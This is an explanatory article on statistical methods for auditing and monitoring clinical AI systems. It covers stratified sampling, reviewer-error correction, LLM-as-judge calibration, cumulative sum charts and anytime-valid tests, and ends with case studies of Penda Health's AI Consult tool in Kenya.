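With two errors among the 50 high-risk outputs reviewed and none among the 50 others, the estimated overall error rate is 0.1 × 4% = 0.4%. Weighting each reviewed output by the number of outputs it represents gives the same result. The weight is 200/50 = 4 in the high-risk group and 1,800/50 = 36 in the rest, so the two errors represent eight errors in 2,000 outputs.

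The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value because of the luck of the draw. For a simple random sample it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or about 0.71 percentage points in the example. For the stratified sample it is

√(0.1² × 0.04 × 0.96/50 + 0.9² × 0.0011 × 0.9989/50),

or about 0.51 points. (Both figures would be slightly smaller, 0.69 and 0.48, with an adjustment for how much of each group the reviewers have read.) To reach 0.51 points with simple random sampling, the hospital would need to review nearly twice as many outputs.

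This is a gain, but being off by half a point is still a lot when the rate is half a percent. The weights also make the estimate vary more from week to week. In about one week in 18, the reviewers will find an error among the 50 ordinary outputs, and because that error stands for 36, it adds 1.8 points to the estimate. The hospital also learns less about the ordinary outputs, because it reviews 50 of them a week instead of about 90. If all 50 are correct, the rule of three still allows an error rate of up to 6% in that group.

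The best way to divide the reviews depends on the sizes of the groups and how much correctness varies within them. If the hospital matched the sample to the group sizes, with 10 high-risk outputs and 90 others, the standard error would be 0.70 points, barely better than with no groups. The best split is about 40 and 60, which gives 0.50. An equal split is close to the best here but can be a poor choice elsewhere. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, simulated audits of the language model GPT-5.5's answers to a large set of multiple-choice questions. They grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence and drew 200 at a time. The typical error was 4.56 points when they took equal numbers from each group and 2.46 when they matched the sample to the group sizes. Taking equal numbers wasted reviews on groups that held very few answers.

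A wrong guess about which group is risky can make the estimate less precise. If both groups in the example actually had an error rate of 0.5%, the equal split would give a standard error of 0.90 points, compared with 0.71 from simple random sampling. The estimate would still be right on average, because the weights depend on the group sizes and not on the guess. A hospital that isn't sure where its errors are should therefore oversample the suspected group only moderately, and it can change the split once it has some results.

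### Complaints and low-confidence outputs

Many hospitals already review the outputs that clinicians complain about. These reviews are worth doing, because a complaint is far more likely than a random output to involve a real error, but they can't give an error rate. Three complaints in a week of 2,000 outputs might mean that the system made three errors, or that it made 30 and clinicians noticed and reported a tenth of them. If complaints rise from three to six, the system might have become worse, or the reporting button might have become more convenient. Drug regulators have the same problem with side effects that doctors and patients choose to report. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, regulatory guidance advises against using the rate of such reports to say how common a side effect is.

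Reviewing the outputs the system is least confident about has a similar flaw. Suppose reviewers read the week's 100 least confident outputs and find four errors. The error rate among those outputs is 4%, but the reviewers have learned nothing about the other 1,900. Choi and colleagues give a formula for the range of overall error rates consistent with such a review. Here the range runs from 0.2%, if the other outputs are all correct, to 95.2%, if they are all wrong. The upper end is implausible, but ruling it out requires information from outside the review.

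Such a review misses confident errors, which language models often make. Choi and colleagues tested eight models on a second set of questions, which combined text and images, and all eight were overconfident on average, one by almost 60 percentage points. Clinicians are probably also less likely to question a confident suggestion at sign-off, so the errors this kind of review misses may be the ones most likely to reach patients.

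The hospital can use both kinds of case to estimate an overall error rate if it knows each output's chance of selection and none of those chances is zero. It counts each error it finds as 1/π errors, where π is that output's chance of selection, and divides the sum by the total number of outputs, including those not reviewed. For example, the hospital could review 50 of the 100 least confident outputs and 50 of the other 1,900. An error in the first group would count as 2 and one in the second as 38. The confidence scores don't have to be accurate, because the hospital uses them only to form the groups. In the simulations by Choi and colleagues, the estimates for GPT-5.5 were almost exactly right on average.

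The hospital can include complaints in the calculation in the same way. If clinicians complain about five outputs, the hospital reviews all five, each with a weight of 1, and adds a random 95 of the remaining 1,995, each with a weight of 21. If it reviews only the complaints that look serious, it no longer knows how likely it was to select each case, so it should keep those cases out of the rate.

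### Reviewing only positive outputs

A scan the system has flagged is an obvious candidate for review, because there is a specific claim to check. The simpler of the Royal College of Radiologists' two pneumothorax audits covers only flagged scans. If a scan does show a pneumothorax, the auditor also checks the emergency department's notes to see whether staff had recognised it before the report arrived.

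In the earlier example of 1,000 chest X-rays, this audit would show that 45 of the 140 flags, or 32%, were correct. The result would be the same whether the system had missed five pneumothoraces or 50, even though its sensitivity would be 90% (45 of 50) with five missed and 47% (45 of 95) with 50 missed. A department that ran only this simple audit would not notice the difference. If an update made the software more cautious about flagging X-rays, the positive predictive value might even improve while the system missed more patients.

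The College's fuller audit includes unflagged scans, but experts re-examine only those on which the system and the radiologist's report disagree. Suppose that 60 of the 1,000 patients had a pneumothorax, and that the system and the radiologist both missed 10 of them. The audit would count those 10 as true negatives, so it would produce the same table as in the earlier example, with 45 cases detected, 5 missed and 855 true negatives. It would report a sensitivity of 90%, when the real figure is 45 out of 60, or 75%. Specificity would hardly change. The College also proposes an "enhanced detection rate", the share of all confirmed cases that the radiologist missed and the system detected. With six such cases, the audit would put this rate at 12% instead of 10%, because the denominator would omit the 10 patients whom both missed.

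The difference depends on how often the radiologist and the system fail on the same scans. This may well happen often, because a small pneumothorax hidden behind a rib is hard for both to detect, and a radiologist who has seen that the system raised no flag may look less carefully.

Statisticians have long objected to this design. In its statistical guidance on diagnostic tests, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls it discrepant resolution and lists it among inappropriate practices. The FDA says it knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity by resolving only the disagreements, even with a perfect reference standard. It asks for a reference standard on at least some cases where the two methods agree.

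In the example, the department could add to the review a random 100 of the 855 scans recorded as true negatives. That sample would have about a 70% chance of including at least one of the 10 hidden cases, and each case found would represent between eight and nine among the 855. A third person looking at the same X-ray might miss the same pneumothorax, so a CT scan or a later X-ray would be a better check for patients who had one. Those patients tend to be sicker, however, so the department can't simply drop the others.

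The College says that full checking may be unnecessary when a department only wants to detect a change over time, as long as it uses the same method each time. The College's shortcut is reasonable for this purpose if the share of cases that both the radiologist and the system miss stays roughly constant, but that share could rise if radiologists came to rely more on the system.

### Correcting for reviewers who make mistakes

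Even a well-drawn sample gives the wrong rate if the reviewers misjudge the outputs. Sensitivity and specificity here describe how well the reviewers detect wrong outputs. The observed error rate then has two parts, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out for language models that grade answers:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

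The first part is the errors that reviewers catch, and the second is the correct outputs to which they object. Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose reviewers mark 24.5% of draft notes as wrong, and tests with planted errors show that their sensitivity is 70% and their specificity is 95%. The true rate is (0.245 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.195/0.65, or 30%. The observed rate was too low because the reviewers missed more errors than they raised false alarms.

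For rare errors the bias usually goes the other way. With a true rate of 0.5%, a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 99%, reviewers would mark about 1.35% of outputs as wrong, mostly because of false alarms. The formula corrects this to 0.5% only if the hospital enters exactly the right specificity. If it entered 99.5%, it would calculate a true rate of 1.2%, and if it entered 98.5%, it would get a negative number. To measure a specificity of 99% to within half a percentage point, the hospital would need reviewers to judge about 1,500 outputs known to be correct.

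Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that takes account of this uncertainty. Write *q* for the observed rate among *n* reviewed outputs, *r* for the corrected rate, and *Se* and *Sp* for a sensitivity and specificity measured on *m*₁ wrong and *m*₀ correct test cases. The variance of the corrected rate is then approximately

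[*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *r*² × *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *r*)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)².

When errors are rare, *r*² is tiny and (1 − *r*)² is close to 1, so uncertainty about the specificity matters far more than uncertainty about the sensitivity. With 100 reviews, 40 planted errors and 200 known-correct cases, the standard error in the example is about 2 percentage points, while the true rate is only 0.5%. The standard error is larger for poor reviewers because the denominator is smaller. If sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, the reviewers can barely tell wrong outputs from correct ones, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable.

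When errors are rare, removing false alarms works better than correcting for them statistically. If a second clinician checks every output the first marks as wrong and rejects the mistaken objections, specificity is close to 100% and the formula reduces to the observed rate divided by the sensitivity. In the example, that is 0.35%/0.7 = 0.5%, with a standard error of about 0.8 points instead of 2. The second clinician would check only one or two outputs a week. The hospital would still need planted errors to measure sensitivity, since nobody rechecks the outputs the first reviewer passed.

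### Combining a human sample with an automated reviewer

An automated reviewer, such as a language model that compares notes with transcripts, can judge all 2,000 outputs. Its raw count is biased for the same reasons as a person's. To correct the count, a hospital might have clinicians label some of the outputs, use those labels to measure the model's sensitivity and specificity, and apply the same formula. Whether this saves clinicians any work depends on how well the model separates wrong outputs from correct ones.

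Choi and colleagues compared this approach with spending the same human effort on a plain random sample. They had eight models judge one another's answers to two sets of exam questions, which gave 56 pairs of judge and judged model on each set. The automated judge reduced the human labels needed in 6 pairs on the first set and in none on the second. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but a judge that approved everything would have been right about 80.5%, because GPT-5.5 answered that share of the questions correctly. Using Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge would have taken four times as many human labels as checking answers directly. These were multiple-choice questions, and the comparison left out the effort of finding enough wrong answers to calibrate the judge, so real savings would probably be even smaller.

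Prediction-powered inference uses the human labels differently. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have a few careful measurements and many machine predictions, and it gives valid confidence intervals without any assumption about how good the predictions are. Clinicians review a random sample, and the automated reviewer judges everything, including that sample. The estimate is

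human rate in sample + λ × (automated rate in all outputs − automated rate in sample),

where λ is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that sets how much the automated reviewer counts.

Suppose the 2,000 outputs are draft notes, and the automated reviewer flags 620 of them, or 31%. In a random sample of 100 notes, clinicians find errors in 28, and the automated reviewer flags 33. Because the reviewer flags a slightly larger share of the sample than of the whole set, the clinicians' 28% is probably a little too high. The adjusted estimate is 28 + λ(31 − 33), which gives 26% with λ = 1 and 26.6% with λ = 0.69.

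*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) states that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even when the automated judgements are biased. If the automated reviewer flagged twice as many notes as it should, it would do so in both the sample and the whole set, and the excess would largely cancel. A good automated reviewer does make the estimate more precise. If 30% of notes contain an error and the automated reviewer has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, the standard error with 100 human reviews falls from 4.6 percentage points to 3.3. Without the automated reviewer, the hospital would need about 190 human reviews to reach the same precision.

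The method helps much less when errors are rare. In the main example, where 0.5% of outputs are wrong, even an automated reviewer with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity would flag 48 outputs a week, 40 of them wrongly. With λ = 1, these false flags add enough noise to double the standard error, from 0.71 points to about 1.4. *PPI++* (2023) identifies this problem with the original method and solves it by choosing λ from the data, so that a poor automated reviewer gets little weight. Here the best λ is about 0.17, which reduces the standard error only from 0.71 to 0.66.

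A hospital in this position would do better to use the automated reviewer's flags to draw the sample. With the same 100 reviews, clinicians could read all 48 flagged outputs and a random 52 of the 1,952 that were not flagged. On average they would see eight of the week's ten errors, and the standard error would be about 0.43 points. These figures assume a better automated reviewer than any that Fox and colleagues tested for missing facts. With a worse one, the estimate would still be right on average, because the random 52 represent everything the automated reviewer passed.

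*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a design of this kind to audit AI systems that recommended tests, treatments and discharges as real and published cases unfolded day by day. A language model rated every decision for potential harm. The team then drew 300 of the 1,289 complete sequences of decisions, oversampling those the model had rated unsafe, and three annotators with clinical backgrounds rated each decision in them. Senior physicians settled the widest disagreements. After weighting by 1/π, the human ratings classed 23.5% of decisions as potentially unsafe, less than half the language model's 50.0%.

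The correction can only be as good as the human labels. In a pilot by Chen and colleagues, ten annotators rated the same 50 decisions and agreed only slightly on which were potentially unsafe (a kappa of 0.16). The 23.5% therefore reflects one panel's standard, and another panel might have produced a different rate. The sample also left a wide margin of error. After annotators had read 120 complete sequences, the team estimated that 55.2% of the hospital cases with an acceptable final diagnosis had included a potentially unsafe decision, with a 95% interval from 42.9% to 66.9%.

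Newer methods let the chance of human review vary between outputs. In *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026) propose a method for monitoring healthcare AI in which that chance rises with the likely error in the automated judgement. The hospital can also choose between a cheap and an expensive automated reviewer for each case. On three healthcare datasets, the method's confidence intervals at tight budgets were about 10% to 40% narrower than those of a similar method that uses one automated reviewer. All three tests used existing data, and in one the team created the errors by altering laboratory values. Brawand and colleagues warn that if the estimates of uncertainty are poor, the method can select too few patients from some group for review and hide a decline in that group's care.

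If a hospital reuses one labelled sample for months, subtracting a fixed number of points can give the wrong error rate once the true rate changes. Suppose 30% of notes in the sample contained an error and the automated reviewer flagged 31%, so the hospital subtracts one point from later results. If a software update then cuts the true rate to 10%, the automated reviewer will flag 17%, and subtracting one point gives 16%. The older correction, which uses the automated reviewer's sensitivity (0.80) and specificity (0.90), would still give the true rate: (0.17 + 0.90 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 10%. Lee and colleagues recommend it for this reason when the labelled cases and the current ones differ in their mix. However, it requires sensitivity and specificity to have stayed the same, and an update that introduces a new kind of error could change both. A hospital can avoid relying on that assumption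 by having humans review a fresh random sample of current outputs.

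## How soon does repeated review show that a system has got worse?

Suppose the serious error rate of the system with 2,000 outputs a week rises from 0.5% to 2%, so that it makes 40 serious errors a week instead of 10. The hospital still reviews a random 100 outputs each week and needs a rule for when to investigate. Even at the usual 0.5% rate, about 39% of samples contain at least one serious error, so a single error can't be the trigger. The hospital might instead investigate when a sample contains three or more.

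At an error rate of 0.5%, a sample of 100 contains three or more errors in about 1.4% of weeks, so the hospital gets a false alarm about once in 70 weeks. At 2%, a sample contains that many errors in about 32% of weeks, and detection takes about three weeks on average. In that time the system produces about 120 wrong outputs, and the reviewers see about six of them. About one time in ten, detection takes more than six weeks.

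| Errors in the weekly sample that trigger an alarm | Average time between false alarms at 0.5% | Average time to detect a rise to 2% | Serious errors made before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 11 weeks | 1.7 weeks | about 70 |
| 3 or more | 71 weeks | 3.1 weeks | about 120 |
| 4 or more | 600 weeks | 7.1 weeks | about 280 |

These figures assume the reviewers notice every error in the outputs they open. If they notice 70%, the three-error rule takes about six weeks to detect the rise, and about 240 wrong outputs pass. The figures also assume the hospital knows its starting error rate, which is hard to measure when errors are rare. If the rate had been 0.8% all along, the rule would give a false alarm about every 21 weeks.

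### Adding up the evidence from past weeks

The three-error rule uses only the current week's errors. Two errors a week for ten weeks would never trigger it, even though that adds up to 20 errors and a system with a 0.5% error rate would produce about five in that time.

A cumulative sum chart keeps a running total instead. Each week, the hospital adds the number of errors its reviewers found and subtracts a fixed allowance. If the total would fall below zero, it goes back to zero:

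*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *X*ₜ − *k*),

where *S*ₜ is the total after week *t*, *X*ₜ is the number of errors found that week and *k* is the allowance. The hospital investigates when the total reaches a limit. The allowance should lie between the number of errors expected in a normal week (0.5 here) and the number expected after the decline (2), so 1 is a reasonable choice. In normal weeks the total then tends to fall back to zero, while after the decline it rises by about one a week. With a limit of four, four weeks with two errors each are enough for an alarm.

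This chart gives a false alarm about once in 650 weeks, slightly less often than the rule of four errors in one week. But it detects the rise to 2% in about 4.5 weeks instead of 7.1, so about 180 wrong outputs pass instead of 280. It helps more when the decline is smaller. If the error rate rises only to 1%, the chart takes about 24 weeks and the four-error rule about 54. That is still almost half a year, and with 100 reviews a week, no choice of limit will make detection quick without many more false alarms.

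Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding*, adapted this kind of chart to clinical risk scores. Their chart's limit changes over time to keep the chance of any false alarm during the whole monitoring period at a chosen level, which was 10% in their simulations. False alarms were more common than that when they had few cases to estimate the starting performance from. They also ran the chart on past surgical records for a calculator that predicts nausea and vomiting after an operation. The chart raised an alarm about the fixed version of the calculator during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a version that they continually retrained stayed accurate.

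### A rise from 3% to 8% between audits

Many departments audit a batch of cases every few months and compare the result with the previous batch's. In the earlier example from the Royal College of Radiologists, disagreement rises from 3% to 8%, but the College does not say how many cases each audit covers.

A department needs about 325 cases in each audit to have an 80% chance of detecting such a rise with a test at the usual 5% level. With 100 cases, the chance is about one in three. If the percentages refer to patients who have a pneumothorax, and 5% of chest X-rays show one, as in the earlier example, each audit needs about 6,500 X-rays to include 325 such patients.

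A department that skips the test and acts whenever the disagreement rate rises by five points will often react to chance if its audits are small. If the true rate stays at 5% and each audit covers 50 cases, the second audit will show a rise of five points or more about one time in eight.

That may be acceptable if the response is minor. The College's responses range from additional sampling to temporary suspension. A department could start extra reviews on weak evidence and demand much stronger evidence before it switches the system off. If the department looks only for increases and accepts a 10% chance of a false alarm, about 190 cases per audit are enough.

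### Why frequent checking causes false alarms

If a system hasn't changed, a test at the 5% significance level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time a hospital applies it to new data. Across 20 separate batches, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Pooling the data doesn't solve the problem. If the hospital tests a growing data set ten times as it adds cases, the chance is about 19%, and it continues to rise with further tests. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a false alarm becomes certain with unlimited checking. Someone who checks a dashboard every morning and stops at the first significant result is testing repeatedly in this way, perhaps without realising it.

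Anytime-valid tests stay within their stated false-alarm rate however often the hospital checks the results. Such a test can be understood as a bet against the system. The hospital starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the error rate is above 0.5%, on terms that give no expected profit if it isn't. For example, each wrong output could multiply the stake by 0.02/0.005 = 4, and each correct one by 0.98/0.995, or about 0.985. Each multiplier is the probability of that result at an error rate of 2% divided by its probability at 0.5%.

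A sample of 100 with no errors multiplies the stake by about 0.22, and a sample with two errors multiplies it by about 3.6. Three weeks in a row with two errors each would raise a stake of 1 to about 47. If the true error rate is 0.5% or lower, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The hospital can therefore check after every case, raise an alarm when the stake reaches 20, and have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the system's whole life.

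The disadvantage is that the stake shrinks during a long good period. After ten ordinary weeks it would typically be less than a thousandth of its original size, so a later decline would take longer to detect. Zhou and colleagues test a version that divides the stake among many possible starting dates, so that some remains when a decline begins. The cumulative sum chart handles the same problem by keeping its total at or above zero, but a simple chart with a fixed limit will eventually produce a false alarm. A hospital that can investigate a false alarm every few years will probably prefer the chart.

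### Choosing the next case from earlier results

Anytime-valid tests also let reviewers choose each case based on what they have already found. If the first few errors all concern housing, a reviewer can open more cases about housing. Ordinary tests don't allow this, because their calculations assume a sampling plan fixed in advance.

In a May 2026 paper, Zhou and colleagues tried this on a language model that extracts social information from clinical notes, such as whether a patient has stable housing or a relative to contact. People had already labelled all 28 categories in each of the 81 notes. The model agreed with the human labels in 88% of the 2,268 comparisons. By category, agreement ranged from 58%, for whether the patient was a high priority, to 100%, for the date of last substance use. A random sample of 100 comparisons would include only three or four per category, so it would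 give a fair estimate of overall agreement but might not reveal which categories had low agreement.

The experiment tested whether the model had a failure mode, which the team defined as a group that made up at least 5% of cases and had agreement below 83%. An auditing program began with 20 random comparisons. It then used the text of the notes and the category definitions to predict where the model would probably be wrong, chose the next comparison based on those predictions, and updated them after each answer. It could request up to 400 labels.

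The program learned to sample weak categories more often, with a correlation of −0.84 between how often it sampled a category and the agreement in that category. Combined with the best anytime-valid test, it found the failure mode more often and with fewer labels than the sampling plans fixed in advance, except for one that was given the weak categories from the start. In a separate experiment with simulated failures, fixed plans often passed a system that had a weakness. Zhou and colleagues report that some audits can reach a conclusion after as few as 20 cases.

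Like a review of complaints, such an audit can't give an overall error rate, so it can't replace the random sample. If it finds nothing, that may be because the program searched badly. If it finds a weakness, it can't show that the weakness is new. The 58% category, for example, may have been poor from the first day. The experiment used existing labels, so it didn't test how the method works when clinicians review live cases. A hospital with 100 reviews a week could reasonably use most of them on a random sample for its chart and the rest on this kind of search.

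### Testing for changed data, then for worse performance

Human labels are the expensive part of all these methods. Dolin and colleagues propose using fewer by splitting monitoring into two tests. The first compares data from before deployment with recent data to see whether the patients or the inputs have changed. If they have, the second checks whether the system's performance has fallen by more than an agreed tolerance. The first test needs no labels for patient characteristics and other inputs, so the hospital can run it on every case and call in reviewers when the data have changed.

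The second test compares two hypotheses:

*H*₀: *M*₀ − *M*₁ ≤ τ

*H*₁: *M*₀ − *M*₁ > τ

Here *M*₀ is the performance before deployment, *M*₁ is the current performance and τ is the largest drop the hospital will tolerate. A variant checks only whether *M*₁ is below a fixed minimum, without comparing it with *M*₀. The tolerance matters because a large enough sample will reveal even a drop that makes no difference to patients.

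Under this arrangement, however, the system passes unless the evidence shows that it has become worse. Suppose accuracy was 95% and the tolerance is two points. If accuracy falls to 90% and the hospital reviews 100 cases, the test will miss the fall about seven times in ten, so a pass from a small sample is weak evidence that accuracy has held up. The hospital could reverse the hypotheses, so that the system passes only if the evidence shows that performance is still within the tolerance, but this would take more reviews.

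The first test also has limits because it examines only the inputs. Dolin and colleagues distinguish changes in the inputs (covariate shift), changes in how common the condition is (label shift), and changes in the relationship between the two (concept drift). A new treatment guideline might change which patients deteriorate while their ages and blood results look the same as before. The input test can't detect that, and the separate test they propose for concept drift needs labels, so a hospital should keep reviewing some cases even when the input test finds nothing. With thousands of records, the input test will also pick up harmless changes, such as a slightly older group of patients in winter.

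The position paper suggests getting more from limited labels by choosing cases where the model is most uncertain, or by using substitutes that arrive sooner, such as readmission within 30 days instead of 90. Substitutes can become less reliable over time. The paper leaves several problems open, including how to detect a gradual decline in performance for a small group of patients. It also covers only predictive models, so it offers no ready method for draft notes.

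### Signals that need no review

Between full audits, a hospital can watch for drift by tracking the flag rate, as described earlier, or the turnaround time, which the Royal College of Radiologists also suggests. It can track input statistics too, such as patients' ages, the proportion of missing blood results, or the scanner and software version recorded with each image.

These signals are fast because they use all the data. If a system normally flags 14% of 2,000 scans a week, chance alone moves that share by less than a percentage point in most weeks. A rise to 17% would stand out within a week, while a review of 100 cases might take months to show a change in the error rate.

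The College's guidance describes a breast screening case in which an AI tool's recall rate, the share of women it would call back for further tests, tripled after a software upgrade to the mammography machines. The upgrade had altered the contrast and processing of the images, and the tool was sensitive to both, though the AI hadn't changed.

The College's figure of nearly 50% of studies flagged after the upgrade comes from applying the manufacturer's default threshold to the data as a whole. The tool was also tested on stored images with an initial threshold adjusted to the site. It would have recalled 8–13% of women a month with the machines' old software and 24–39% with the new. Four machines received the upgrade at different times, and the recall rate for each jumped when its own software changed. The radiologists who read the same images first recalled about 4–7% of women a month before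 the upgrade and 3–8% after it. If the mix of women had changed, the radiologists' rate would probably have changed too, so a department should plot the two rates together.

The jump was visible without reviewing any cases, but correcting it took labelled images, including confirmed cancers. With a separate threshold for each of the two software versions, the tool's overall recall rate was 13%, and it would still have recalled 91% of the cancers that screening had found. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a later study of Google's mammography AI, reports a similar problem. When the team ran the system at 12 sites without letting it affect care, the data differed enough from the earlier test data that the threshold needed recalibration.

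A steady flag rate is much weaker evidence than a jump. In the earlier pneumothorax example, the system flags 140 of 1,000 X-rays, 45 of them correctly. If it began to flag 115 healthy patients and only 25 of the 50 true cases, its sensitivity would fall from 90% to 50%, but it would still flag 140 X-rays.

### When treatment makes a correct warning look wrong

Even a complete record of what happened to every patient can make a risk score look less accurate than it is. Suppose software warns that 100 patients are at high risk of septic shock, and 40 of them would develop it with standard care. Doctors give 80 of the 100 early antibiotics, which cut each treated patient's risk from 40% to 10%. About eight treated and eight untreated patients then go into shock, so the warnings appear to have been correct for only 16% of patients instead of 40%.

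The system appears worse when doctors respond better to its warnings. If they had treated only 40 of the patients, the apparent figure would have been 28%. A hospital whose staff gradually came to trust the warnings would therefore see the positive predictive value fall, and a cumulative sum chart would eventually signal a decline that had not happened. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, describe this bias for a model that predicts unplanned readmission, where the treatment is an early follow-up appointment. They add that the negative predictive value can look better than it is.

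One remedy is to look only at patients who did not get the extra treatment. The model rated most of them as low risk, so their average outcome doesn't represent everyone, but the hospital can compare patients with the same predicted risk. In the sepsis example, 8 of the 20 untreated high-risk patients went into shock, which is the expected 40%. The 2022 paper by Feng and colleagues shows that this works if doctors choose whom to treat using the prediction and other recorded information. It can also work if they use unrecorded information, provided that the resulting bias stays constant over time, but neither condition is easy to check.

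This method also leaves fewer patients to learn from, and the number falls further when doctors trust the system. In the paper's simulations, when doctors treated nearly everyone whose predicted risk was above 50%, a decline in performance that mainly affected high-risk patients took much longer to detect. The paper mentions withholding the recommendation for some patients at random, where that is ethical, which would provide outcomes the software had not influenced.

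Sampled review is another way round the problem for some systems. A pneumothorax is visible on the X-ray whatever the doctors do next, so treatment doesn't affect whether the flag was right. For a sepsis warning, reviewers could read the record up to the alert and judge whether the patient already showed signs of infection. Their judgment would still be an opinion about a risk, but it wouldn't depend on the outcome as long as nobody told them what happened afterwards.

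## What has sampled review found in practice, and what has it missed?

One of the most detailed sampled reviews of a medical AI system in everyday use comes from Penda Health, a private network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who can diagnose and prescribe independently but are not doctors. In February 2024 Penda added a tool called AI Consult to its electronic records. When a clinical officer clicked a button, the tool sent the visit notes, without the patient's identity, to the language model GPT-4o. It then displayed the model's advice on diagnosis, tests and treatment, which the officer could follow or ignore.

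### The review of 1,469 consultations

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, studied the advice AI Consult gave from July to September 2024. Clinical officers used the tool in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations. The researchers randomly sampled 1,500 of the consultations in which the officer had asked for the fullest of four kinds of advice. They used 30 to train reviewers and dropped one routine follow-up visit, leaving 1,469, or about 4% of all consultations with AI Consult. The sample of 1,500, which included a doubling of the usual number to allow for similarities between cases, was large enough to measure a 2% rate to within one percentage point.

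They also stratified the sample by age, but in proportion to the number of patients in each group, so it included only 14 people aged 60 or over. The reviewers found no harmful advice for those 14, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 19%. The review covered only the first response in each consultation, which left out 411 of the 1,880 responses.

Penda advertised for reviewers, received 162 applications and chose 30 doctors registered in Kenya. The doctors attended a half-day workshop and then scored the 30 training records. Four of the study's authors, two of them from Penda, had already agreed on the right answers. All 30 doctors passed, but a doctor could pass with up to half of their answers one grade away from the agreed ones.

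A second doctor rated a random 10% of the cases without seeing the first doctor's scores. Agweyu and colleagues put the agreement figures in a supplement and acknowledge in the article that some variability persisted despite the training. One reviewer raised 10 of the 37 most serious concerns, although nobody reviewed more than 120 cases, about 8% of the sample. A hospital that hired a different group of 30 doctors might therefore have found a noticeably different rate of serious errors.

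The reviewers judged that 115 responses (7.8%, 95% confidence interval 6.5% to 9.3%) contained potentially harmful advice, and rated 37 of these as major concerns and 78 as minor. The most common problems were an unsuitable medicine (54 responses) and failure to mention a critical alternative diagnosis (37 responses). If the same rate held in all 36,670 consultations, AI Consult gave potentially harmful advice about 2,900 times in three months.

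Invented or clinically inaccurate content appeared in 3.4% of responses. In one, the model misread "FGC", the officer's abbreviation for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". The reviewers judged that 99% of responses fully or mostly followed local guidelines. Only 14 responses did not, so a review that checked only guideline adherence would have missed at least 101 of the 115 harmful responses.

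### Whether clinicians followed the harmful advice

Clinical officers fully adopted the harmful advice in 25 of the 115 cases and partly adopted it in 42 (58% in total), but they acted on only 22% of the advice that could have reduced a risk in their original plan. Penda's quality team checked follow-up records and incident reports for the 115 patients and found no resulting harm.

Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice. Part of this gap may come from how the study counted acting on advice. The team re-examined the major concerns and found that most involved advice that endorsed or missed a mistake already in the officer's notes. An officer can "adopt" such advice by changing nothing, whereas adopting good advice usually means changing the plan. Officers who ignored AI Consult completely would therefore still seem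 to follow some of its bad advice and none of its good advice. In 62% of consultations, the officers made no changes in response to the tool.

### An earlier audit that found no harmful advice

Penda had already audited the same version of AI Consult soon after its launch. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda's quality team scored the tool's responses in 100 randomly selected cases from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). The team found no unsafe advice. It gave 64 responses a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3, and could not assess one because the notes had too little detail.

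If 7.8% of responses had been harmful by the team's standard, the probability of finding none among 99 would have been about 1 in 3,000, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between the two reviews. If the team counted only what the later reviewers called major concerns (2.5%), it would have found none about 8% of the time. A stricter definition of harm probably explains much of the difference. The first reviewers also worked for the organisation that had built the tool, which may have made them more forgiving.

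The small audit helped to change the system. The quality team noticed many cases where officers had ignored correct and useful advice, and Penda redesigned AI Consult to run in the background. The new version shows a green tick for no concerns, a yellow bell for moderate ones and a red pop-up for serious ones. Penda began introducing it on 30 January 2025, the day it advertised for reviewers for the larger study. That study was far more informative, but its findings came too late to protect anyone from the version it examined.

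### Later studies of the redesigned system

For the study by Korom and colleagues, which OpenAI funded and helped to analyse, Penda gave the new version to a random half of its clinical officers. A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, then rated the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which officers had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI Consult. Two doctors rated each of 1,387 visits, and they agreed little on whether there was an error (a kappa of 0.22 to 0.29). The low agreement affects the comparison less than the absolute error rates, because the same panel rated both groups blind.

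The doctors also found treatment errors in 33.6% of visits where AI Consult's final verdict on the treatment was green. Some of these findings may reflect a strict panel, but a hospital that reviews only the cases an AI system flags could miss many errors.

Penda's own monitoring found a different problem. It tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. In the first month, this share was only slightly lower among officers with the tool than among those for whom it ran in shadow mode. Managers read some of the alerts, judged them generally good and concluded that officers were disregarding them. After Penda made the tool faster and started coaching, the share fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the other.

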